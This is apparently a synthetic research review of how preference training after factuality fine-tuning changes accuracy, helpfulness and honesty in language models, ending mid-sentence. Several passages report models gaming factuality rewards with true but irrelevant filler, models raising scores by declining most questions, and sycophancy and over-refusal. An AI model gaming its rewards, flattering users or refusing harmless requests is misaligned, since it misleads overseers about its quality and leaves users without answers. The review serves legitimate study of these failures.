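# Effects of human preference feedback on helpfulness and honesty in factuality-trained language models

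## The terms and the two kinds of training

Large language models produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers train them in stages, and two of the later stages can have conflicting effects on their answers. Factuality training is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) with data or rewards that favour answers with more true claims and fewer false ones. Preference training moves a model towards the answers that judges chose over others, where the judges may be people or another model standing in for them. Adding human preference training to a factuality-trained model could make its answers more useful, less accurate, or both. It could also change how openly the model states its uncertainty.

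### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a model how Mary I came to the English throne. It might answer in any of these ways:

- Thin: "Mary became queen in July 1553, after Edward VI died."
- Full: "Parliament restored Mary to the succession in the 1540s. Edward VI named Lady Jane Grey as heir instead. Mary gathered supporters in East Anglia and defeated Jane's army in a battle outside London. The Privy Council proclaimed her queen on 19 July 1553."
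- Hedged: "I think Mary followed Edward VI in 1553, and there may have been a rival claimant, but I'm not certain."
- "I don't know."

There was no battle; Jane's support collapsed first. So the full answer makes five claims, and four of them are true.

A model is truthful when what it says is true, and honest when what it says matches what it internally treats as true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms formally. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if and only if Y equals y, and honest if and only if y is the value that the model's internal representation of the world makes most probable, given what the model has observed.

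An honest answer can therefore be false. If the model absorbed the battle from a historical novel and nothing corrected it, the full answer is honest. The same answer is dishonest if the model internally treats the battle as fiction and includes it to make the answer more vivid. *Representation Engineering* (2023) likewise divides untruths into capability failures and dishonesty, and points out that the usual truthfulness tests cannot distinguish the two because they check only the output.

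To test honesty, researchers need some way to tell what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as operationally undefined when researchers cannot determine what a model believes. The formal definition also covers only the model's best guess. A model that gives one explanation a 40% chance and its nearest rival 35% meets the definition if it states the first one flatly, but it is not honest in the fuller sense, which includes conveying how sure it is.

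A true answer can also mislead. Every word of the thin answer is correct, yet it suggests that the inheritance was uncontested, when a rival had already claimed the crown. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish narrow truthfulness, which only requires avoiding false statements, from broad truthfulness, which also requires not misleading people with true ones. They note that a system that has no beliefs and makes no statements trivially satisfies the logical definitions of truthfulness and honesty. They also describe a risk that applies directly to preference training. If training rewards both stating a falsehood and being honest, the model can do both by coming to believe the falsehood.

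Helpfulness is how well an answer serves what the user asked for. Someone writing an essay on the succession gets much more from the full answer than from the thin one, but including the battle would make the essay worse. A judge who has never read about 1553 has no obvious reason to choose the thin answer.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model, which is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. Calibration is therefore a property of many answers taken together, and a single hedged answer isn't enough to tell whether the hedging was warranted. Wei and colleagues also measure confidence indirectly, by asking the same question 100 times and checking whether more frequent answers are right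 more often.

Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as in "I don't know." That reply contains nothing false about Mary, but it is dishonest if the model does have the answer. Refusal means declining because the request seems harmful or disallowed, and over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. A model that declined the question because Mary's government burned heretics would be over-refusing. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. If the user had asked how many soldiers Mary lost in the battle for London, a sycophantic model would accept the mistaken premise that there was a battle and supply a number.

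### How the training works

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model is trained on a huge body of text to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the weakness of this stage as an objective mismatch, because capturing the statistics of text is a different goal from doing what a user wants.

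In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect good example answers and train the model to imitate them. They don't have to spell out what makes an answer good, but the model learns only from what the examples show.

The next step is to collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless together. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they told judges in the helpfulness task to choose the more helpful and honest response. A single choice therefore mixes several of the notions above, and the data do not record which one decided it.

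Developers then train a reward model, which gives an answer a score r predicting how judges would rate it. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two answers, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even split, a gap of one point means that 73% of judges prefer the higher-scored answer, and a gap of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If 73% of judges preferred the full answer about Mary because they missed the invented battle, the reward model learns a one-point advantage for it. The mistake is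 now part of the reward.

The last stage, policy optimisation, trains the language model itself to earn high scores. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model's way of choosing answers, written π.) The whole sequence goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its usual objective as expected reward minus a penalty:

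$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage, and the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from it. The divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the new model and its probability under the old one. It is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the new model often gives answers that the old one would almost never have given. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers.

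The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies each of the old model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Papers use β in this factor in opposite ways. Rafailov and colleagues use β for the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the old one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) puts β⁻¹ in front of the KL term, so a larger β lets the model move further away. Here, β always means the penalty weight, and η = 1/β means the optimisation strength. A penalty weight of 0.1 therefore gives η = 10, and the β of Shapira and colleagues is η.

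Suppose the starting model gives only the thin and the full answer about Mary, equally often, and the full one scores a point higher. At η = 1, the ideal trained model gives the full answer 73% of the time, the same as the share of judges who prefer it. At η = 3, it does so 95% of the time. Strong optimisation therefore makes the model almost always give the answer that most judges prefer, including the false battle in it.

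Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula above to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. This leaves an awkward normalising term, but the term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared. What remains is a loss to minimise over pairs of a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

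$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against the starting model's. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have more weight in each update.

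DPO can use rankings from any source. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that built the pairs from automatic fact-checking scores. Used this way, DPO is a method of factuality training. Which kind of training a model received therefore depends on who or what ranked the answers, and on what grounds, rather than on the name of the algorithm.

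### What the common measures count

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced FActScore, a measure of factual precision. Annotators or a model break an answer into short claims and check each against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports, averaged over the prompts that the model being tested did not decline. The thin answer about Mary makes two claims, both true, and scores 100%. The full answer scores 80%, and "I don't know" does not count toward the average. Every claim counts equally, and omissions do not lower the score. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I that has high precision but never explains how she got back into the succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

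VeriScore, from Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extracts only claims that evidence could settle, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction, and checks them against web search results. It also gives credit for coverage. If S of an answer's C claims have support, then

$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and the score is zero if S is zero. K is the median number of claims across the responses under comparison. With K = 5, the thin answer scores 0.57 and the full one 0.80, so the ranking flips. Two things need care when reading the scores. K depends on which models are in the comparison, so scores from different studies may not line up. And "unsupported" rarely means refuted: when human annotators checked 320 claims, they found 55% supported and under 3% contradicted, and the search results left the rest open. Terminology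 varies too. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore and calls its coverage half "helpfulness", a much narrower thing than serving the user.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect truthfulness score. The benchmark therefore scores informativeness separately, and a truthfulness figure is hard to interpret without it. By 2025 the test no longer separated leading models well, and *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the saturated benchmarks.

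SimpleQA, the benchmark of Wei and colleagues, has 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each. A grading model marks every response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect even if the model adds that it is not sure. The F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares, correct answers among all questions and correct answers among those attempted. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it can reward guessing. One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score, so a model at 40% benefits from guesses that are only 25% likely to be right. Their alternative score gives one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and minus p for an error. At p = 9, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The benchmark does not cover long answers.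 Haas and colleagues also found wrong labels and heavy repetition in it, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Their cleaned version keeps 1,000 questions.

AlpacaEval uses win rate as a proxy for helpfulness. A model answers 805 instructions, and an AI judge estimates the probability that each answer beats a baseline model's (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. No step checks facts. Length strongly affects the win rate. When the baseline model was told to be concise or detailed, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The length-controlled version fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, then sets that difference to zero. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%, but length still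 had some effect. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%.

None of these scores compares a statement with the model's own beliefs, so none measures honesty. A rise in FActScore after training could mean that the model has become more honest, has become better informed, or has learned to write less.

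### Which training comes first

Developers can combine factuality and preference training in three orders. With factuality first, π_ref in the preference stage is the factuality-trained model. Unless the judges reward accuracy, the KL penalty is then the only part of the standard objective that preserves the earlier gains. It protects them crudely, because it penalizes any departure from the factuality-trained model, whether the change is a warmer tone or a wrong date.

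When preference training comes first instead, the starting model already writes in a way that judges like, and factuality training may weaken this quality, for instance by making answers shorter. The third option is to train for both at once. Chen and colleagues do this with a single reward that adds up factual precision, the amount of correct detail, and whether an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model. The balance then depends on how much weight the developers give each part.

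Published descriptions do not always make clear which kind of training came first. Chen and colleagues, for example, use "base model" for whatever model their training starts from, whether or not it has already had alignment training. An experiment that appears to apply both kinds of training at once may therefore have started from a model that had already had preference training.

The main question is about the first order, factuality training and then preference training, with human judges. Few experiments use exactly this setup. Results from the other orders, or from AI judges, can still show the direction of preference training's effect, but they are weaker evidence of how much of an earlier factuality gain survives. It also matters whether the judges could check the facts. A judge with an encyclopedia open would mark the full answer down for its error about the battle, while a judge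 without one might well reward the answer.

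## Factual accuracy as a training target

People seldom judge the answers in factuality training, because checking facts by hand is slow and expensive. The professional fact-checkers in the study by Min and colleagues took about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Training needs thousands of scored answers, so researchers automate the checking. Most factuality training experiments therefore include no new human preferences. Their results apply to the model before preference training is added, and they leave some doubt about how much more factual that model is.

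### Ranking a model's own answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, worked out a recipe that later methods still build on. It turns fact-checking scores into DPO pairs:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the model. Tian and colleagues drew ten biographies for each person, and six answers to each medical question.
2. Score every answer with FActScore. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims, and a small model fine-tuned for fact-checking compares them with Wikipedia.
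3. Compare the answers to a prompt in every possible pairing. Ten answers give 45 pairs. The higher-scoring answer in each pair becomes the chosen one, and ties drop out.
4. Fine-tune the model on the sampled answers, then run DPO on the pairs.

The training shifts probability among answers the model might already have given, towards those with a smaller share of errors. No one writes correct answers for the model to learn from. This method can also teach the model to leave out true information. Of the two answers about Mary I, the less detailed one has higher precision, so a model trained on that pair would learn to omit the succession dispute as well as the invented battle.

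In these experiments, factuality tuning made answers more accurate without shortening them. With Llama-2 7B, biographies from the supervised model averaged 13.5 correct claims and 6.5 incorrect ones. After factuality tuning, they averaged 19.3 correct and 2.8 incorrect, and precision rose from 69% to 88%. On medical questions, precision rose from 63% to 81%.

Tian and colleagues also tried a score that doesn't require an encyclopedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, a language model answers it 20 times, and the score reflects how well the answers agree. If 70% of the answers give 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year and 30% give 1953, the model's expected confidence is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. This target is closer to honesty than to truthfulness, since it rewards claims the model has high confidence in, even when they are false. Tuning raised precision on biographies to 78–80%, but the answers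 contained fewer correct claims than before.

One test reversed the order of training by applying factuality tuning to Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained with human preference labels. Precision rose from 77% to 82% on biographies and from 62% to 67% on medical questions, while the number of correct claims per biography fell from 21.4 to 20.0. RLHF had therefore left errors that factuality tuning could remove. The test does not show whether the gain would survive if RLHF came second, and the paper leaves open how best to combine the two.

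Training for factual accuracy may also have reduced fluency. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-scored model more fluent than the supervised model in only 33% of 100 comparisons.

### When more accurate examples make a less accurate model

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot study on biographies to test whether a model benefits from training on better answers than its own. They had Llama-2 7B write biographies with retrieved Wikipedia passages in view, then trained the same model to produce such biographies without the passages. For comparison, they trained it on biographies it had written unaided. The training prompts covered about 500 people, and the test covered 183 others.

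| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval-backed biographies to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

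Using DPO to train a model to prefer the retrieval-backed biographies produced by far the least accurate model in the experiment, even though those biographies were by far the most accurate text. The model made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 37 for the corresponding supervised model, but slightly fewer correct ones. In effect, it had learned to imitate retrieval-backed writing without having access to the retrieved information.

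The successful run scored 41.6, only 2.5 points above the untrained model and a far smaller gain than Tian and colleagues reported for nearly the same method. Part of the difference may be because Lin and colleagues deliberately included obscure people, while Tian and colleagues used well-known ones.

### Training on facts the model does not know

Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieval-backed biographies contained facts unknown to the model. Fine-tuning on a fact once or twice is a poor way to teach the model that fact, but the model can learn from such examples to state birthplaces and graduation years whether or not it knows them.

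The pilot can't establish this on its own. Retrieval-backed biographies may also differ from the model's own in style and length, and DPO can learn from any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Stick to What You Know*. They broke human-written training answers into claims and checked whether Qwen3-4B could recall each one before training. For every claim, they wrote five questions and sampled two answers to each. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew an answer confirming it and no more than two drew an answer contradicting it.

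They then built three training sets with the same prompts, the same 1,777 answers to rewrite and the same 302 refusals. Only the share of known claims among the facts in the answers was meant to differ. On biographies of 500 people the results were:

| Known claims in training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims in total | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
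| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Unknown facts clearly did harm, but a set with half unknown facts was about as harmful as one with only unknown facts. The best model got its score by declining to write 43% of the biographies, which also accounts for the drop in the total of supported claims. The biographies it did write had about nine supported claims on average, much like those from the model trained on the even mixture. The number of claims per answer should have been the same across the sets, but it averaged 16.5 in the all-known set and 12.6 in the all-unknown set.

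Becker and colleagues' results also complicate the advice to train a model on its own answers. After supervised training on self-generated answers, as in FLAME, 34.0% of biography claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after training on human-written ones. A model's own answers include fabricated claims, so they are an unreliable guide to what it knows unless ranking or filtering removes those claims first.

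*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers a rival explanation, attributing most of the damage to interference, in which new facts disturb stored facts that resemble them. After learning that "Bergadena", a made-up city, is in Greece, a model began making errors about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about "Loc_fcfb42" had no such effect, even with many new facts. This difference is hard to explain if unknown facts simply teach a model to guess, since both names were equally unknown. Both processes could still operate together.

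The remedy depends on the cause. If the model has learned to guess, developers should remove the unknown facts. If the cause is interference, they can freeze some of the model's parameters or use self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to its own earlier outputs. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a less demanding measure, adding a small number of known facts late in training.

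When human judges choose between two answers from the model itself, the preferred answer mostly contains things the model could already say. But when the preferred answers come from people or from a better-informed model, the data could teach the model to state facts it doesn't know, as FLAME's retrieval-backed pairs did. Careful judging would not prevent this, because every fact in the preferred answer might be true and still be unknown to the model.

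### A reward with three parts

DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers during training and receives a score for each. This gives it far more opportunity to find flaws in the scoring, and Chen and colleagues encountered two such flaws.

A model can achieve high factual precision by saying very little, because an answer with one correct fact has the same precision as an answer with fifty and is much easier to produce. It can also give accurate but irrelevant details. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version of one model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were hard to find, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This answer was both precise and detailed, but most of it was not about Wildes. In the extreme case, a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia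 article in reply to every question.

Their reward has a term for each problem. For an answer with C claims, S of them supported, it is

$$r = \frac{S}{C+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer to the reference}].$$

The three terms measure precision, detail and the AI judge's preference. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, and the logarithm makes each additional detail add less to the score. The reference is the starting model's answer. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

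The 1 added to the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also makes the first term favour longer answers at equal precision: a single correct claim scores 0.5, while fifty correct claims score 0.98. The two answers about Mary I tie on this term, at 2/3 and 4/6. The detail term then favours the fuller answer, despite its false claim about a battle, and a judge who doesn't notice the error may add another μ. Deleting the false claim would raise the first term to 4/5, so overall the reward still favours leaving it out.

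For each prompt, the model writes four answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through instruction and preference training. The results below show each variant's average over six benchmarks. Win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
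|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The variant with the best precision has the worst win rate. Training for precision plus detail produced more correct claims and a higher share of correct claims, but Chen and colleagues found that the model was padding its answers with general statements that were true but irrelevant. Adding the judge's preference to a precision-only target raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by 1.6 points. For their final model, they kept precision and relevance and set λ to zero.

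The offline alternative, DPO on response pairs of similar length ranked by precision, had almost the same precision as the final model (67.8%) but a lower win rate of 37.8%.

This is as close as factuality research has come to measuring what a preference signal adds to a factual one, but it does not directly test the main question. The judge was an AI, both signals acted at once, and the starting model had already had preference training. No person checked the results, which Chen and colleagues attribute to cost.

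A related reward applies to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, score each sentence of this reasoning +1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise.

### The 2026 reproduction

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues reported the first independent attempt to reproduce several of these methods together. They chose five methods: FLAME; FactAlign, which learns from labels on whole answers and single sentences; KnowRL and FAITH, which train mainly on short questions; and what they call FactGRPO, the three-part reward of Chen and colleagues.

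A first round of replications, each in the method's original setting, reproduced none of the methods' results in full. On biographies, FLAME's factual advantage over standard training was 2.6 points, about half the published 5.6, and the claim that it does not reduce helpfulness did not hold up. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model, but a version retrained without part of the training data scored 2.6 points lower. KnowRL's released model did raise its SimpleQA score from 2.0% to 5.7%, but that score excludes declined questions. The model now declined 93% of questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.

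The second part was a common benchmark, for which Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models with the same questions, graders and fact-checker. "Untrained" in their results means without factuality training, since this is the same chat model that Chen and colleagues started from.

| Method | Biography precision | Alpaca-Fact precision | SimpleQA accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy |
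|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 61.8% | 3.4% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 62.1% | 3.2% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 59.8% | 3.2% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 58.2% | 3.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 62.4% | 5.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 10.1% | 4.9% | 17.0% |

(Alpaca-Fact is a set of 253 fact-seeking instructions taken from AlpacaEval.)

No improvement in this table is statistically significant. Two gains did reach significance when the scoring also discarded irrelevant claims. The first, in FAITH's precision on biographies, is an artefact of training on short quiz answers, which had cut the average biography from 274 words to 3 and left the typical response with less than one claim. The second, in FactGRPO's F₁ on biographies, was a rise from 0.325 to 0.342. It is no longer significant if K, the number of claims expected in a full answer, is raised from 20 to 23.

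FactGRPO's higher SimpleQA accuracy came with many more wrong answers. The untrained model declined 81% of the questions and the trained one 41%. Out of 1,000 questions, correct answers rose from 34 to 52, and wrong answers rose from 154 to 534. The supervised stage caused nearly all of this change, before any reward was applied. The same was true of the other methods with a separate supervised stage, where the reward or preference stage changed long-form precision by less than three points.

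#### True claims about the wrong thing

Amatya and colleagues found the Leon Wildes problem on a larger scale. They use "filler" to mean claims that are true but don't address the prompt. For every training method that led to long answers, roughly two fifths of the model's biographies contained some filler, as did a similar share of the untrained model's. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. These figures are upper limits, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals.

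A model trained with FactGRPO without the relevance term answered a request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez by explaining what garden designers do, and scored 0.93 for factuality. Restoring the term made no measurable difference, probably because the judge can add at most 0.1 for relevance. Thirty true claims about gardening in general earn 30/31, or 0.97, while a real biography with 20 of its 30 claims right earns 20/31, or 0.65. The relevance term can decide between answers of similar precision, but it can't make up a gap that large. However, Chen and colleagues got a clear benefit from the same weight over a much longer run.

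#### How far the scores depend on the scorer

The choice of evidence affected the results more than the choice of training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for every method that produced long answers. The ranking also changed, with FactGRPO scoring significantly higher than the untrained model. Replacing GPT-4o with another grader changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels. Two runs of the same claim extractor on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

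Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed, the fact-checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The precision scores are therefore probably too low. More importantly for training, a reward built on this checker would penalize many claims that the evidence supports.

#### Why the null result is not final

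The common benchmark used one 8-billion-parameter model, one training run per method, and smaller training budgets than the original papers. It also used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and Amatya and colleagues say that its result reflects a tenth of the budget rather than the method itself. FLAME is meant to train a model on what that model already knows, but its supervised targets on the common benchmark came partly from another model, Llama-2 70B.

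An earlier rerun suggests otherwise, at least for one model. *Only Say What You Know* uses reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward as a baseline for a different method. Over five benchmarks, average F₁ for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 68.0. For Qwen3 models, it fell from 60.6 to 59.9 at 4 billion parameters and from 65.6 to 65.2 at 8 billion, but rose from 67.5 to 69.2 at 14 billion. The Llama model is the same size and generation as the one in the October benchmark, so its gain makes the short training budget a likelier explanation for FactGRPO's null result there. But VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final score, with no deduction for filler, so some of the gain could come from filler too.

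### What this leaves for preference feedback

Fact-checking doesn't measure whether a claim answers the question, so training needs another signal for relevance. In the ablation by Chen and colleagues, a preference judge provided that signal with little loss of precision. Preferences can also cover readability, on which the Wikipedia-scored model of Tian and colleagues did badly. They can also cover requests to which factual precision hardly applies, such as Lin and colleagues' example of a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

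Human judges might do this better than the AI judges in these experiments, since they know what they wanted from an answer. But they might also reward the confident detail that factuality training is meant to remove.

Training a model on its own ranked answers can probably raise measured precision on the kind of question used in training, but the gain transfers less well to other kinds. When Tian and colleagues tuned Llama-2-Chat on medical questions and tested it on biographies, precision rose by 2 points, compared with 5 after tuning on biographies. It is much less certain that any particular "factuality-trained" model is more factual than the model it came from, so an experiment on preference training has to measure this before preference training begins. Without that measurement, if final precision matches the original model's, researchers can't tell whether preference training erased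 a gain or there was no gain to erase.

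## Helpfulness: what preference training adds, and what it does to accuracy

FLAME's main experiment comes closest to answering the main question. Lin and colleagues tested a factuality-trained Llama-2 70B before and after ordinary preference training. Its win rate rose from 29.1% to 50.4%. Its biographies became less accurate, with the FActScore falling from 49.5 to 46.3, while its answers to more general questions became slightly more accurate.

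Preference training followed factuality training, which is the order this report is about, but a model supplied the preferences instead of people. Most experiments with human judges used models that had no factuality training, so they can't test whether preference training preserves or undoes its effects.

### FLAME's main experiment

The biography pilot had suggested that training a model on a better-informed source can make it less accurate, and the factuality stage builds on that. Lin and colleagues took 3,200 instructions with human answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and used a model to sort them by whether they asked for facts. They trained the new model on the human answers to the 2,187 that did not, and on the pretrained Llama's own answers to the 1,013 that did. To generate those answers, they prompted Llama with five similar instructions and their human answers as examples.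 They used no fact-checker at this stage and only tried to keep unfamiliar facts out of the training data.

Factuality-aware SFT raised the FActScore by 4.8 points on biographies of 183 people and by 2.8 points on Alpaca Fact, compared with ordinary SFT, which used the human answers throughout. It made almost no difference on FAVA, a mixed set of 141 knowledge-heavy instructions. The model was no less helpful, with a 51.2% win rate against ordinary SFT. Sorting the instructions seems to have helped, since a version without it had a win rate of only 47.6%.

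For the preference stage, the factuality-trained model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions. It then graded every answer three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the best and worst average grades for each instruction became a DPO pair, which produced 18,603 pairs. The grading instructions give points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, organisation and expertise, but none specifically for accuracy. The model was also poorly equipped to notice errors, because it graded the answers with the same knowledge it had used to write them. For example, if it had wrongly learned that Mary I won a battle outside London, it would count the battle as useful detail. People influenced the preferences only indirectly, by manually filtering the examples that taught the model to grade.

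The results below show the FActScore on each factuality test, with the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer underneath. Win rates are against ordinary SFT with preference DPO, as judged by GPT-4.

| Llama-2 70B | Ordinary SFT | Ordinary SFT, then preference DPO | Factuality-aware SFT | Factuality-aware SFT, then preference DPO | Factuality-aware SFT, then DPO on preference and factuality pairs |
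|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 27.1% | 50.0% | 29.1% | 50.4% | 51.2% |
| Biographies: FActScore | 44.7 | 42.3 | 49.5 | 46.3 | 47.9 |
| Biographies: correct / wrong | 21.1 / 26.8 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 24.0 / 28.7 | 25.9 / 28.5 |
| Alpaca Fact: FActScore | 38.6 | 41.6 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 48.7 |
| Alpaca Fact: correct / wrong | 16.7 / 29.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 18.3 / 27.7 | 21.6 / 28.8 | 24.1 / 25.5 |
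| FAVA: FActScore | 54.4 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 58.9 |
| FAVA: correct / wrong | 21.2 / 25.8 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 19.3 / 22.4 | 25.4 / 22.0 | 29.0 / 22.2 |

Preference training lowered biography accuracy by 3.2 points in the factuality-trained model and by 2.4 points in the ordinary one. The factuality-trained model kept most of its lead, which fell from 4.8 points to 4.0. Even after preference training, it was more accurate than the ordinary model had been beforehand. On biographies, at least, factuality training was still worth doing before ordinary preference training.

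However, no fine-tuned model in the experiment matched the pretrained Llama on biographies. With five sample biographies in its prompt, the pretrained model scored 53.1, with 15.3 correct claims and 13.5 wrong ones. Every later training stage that added correct claims also added wrong ones.

### Which of the added claims are true

Subtracting the claim counts before preference DPO from those after it gives the net change per answer:

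| Starting model and test | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Correct share of the net addition | Correct share before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality-aware, biographies | +4.1 | +9.2 | 31% | 51% |
| Factuality-aware, Alpaca Fact | +3.3 | +1.1 | 75% | 40% |
| Factuality-aware, FAVA | +6.1 | −0.4 | All | 46% |
| Ordinary, biographies | +3.5 | +8.2 | 30% | 44% |
| Ordinary, Alpaca Fact | +6.2 | +5.6 | 53% | 37% |
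| Ordinary, FAVA | +6.9 | +1.0 | 87% | 45% |

The last two columns show why the same training can raise accuracy on one test and lower it on another. If a model's answers contain S correct claims out of C, and training adds ΔS correct claims out of ΔC new ones, then

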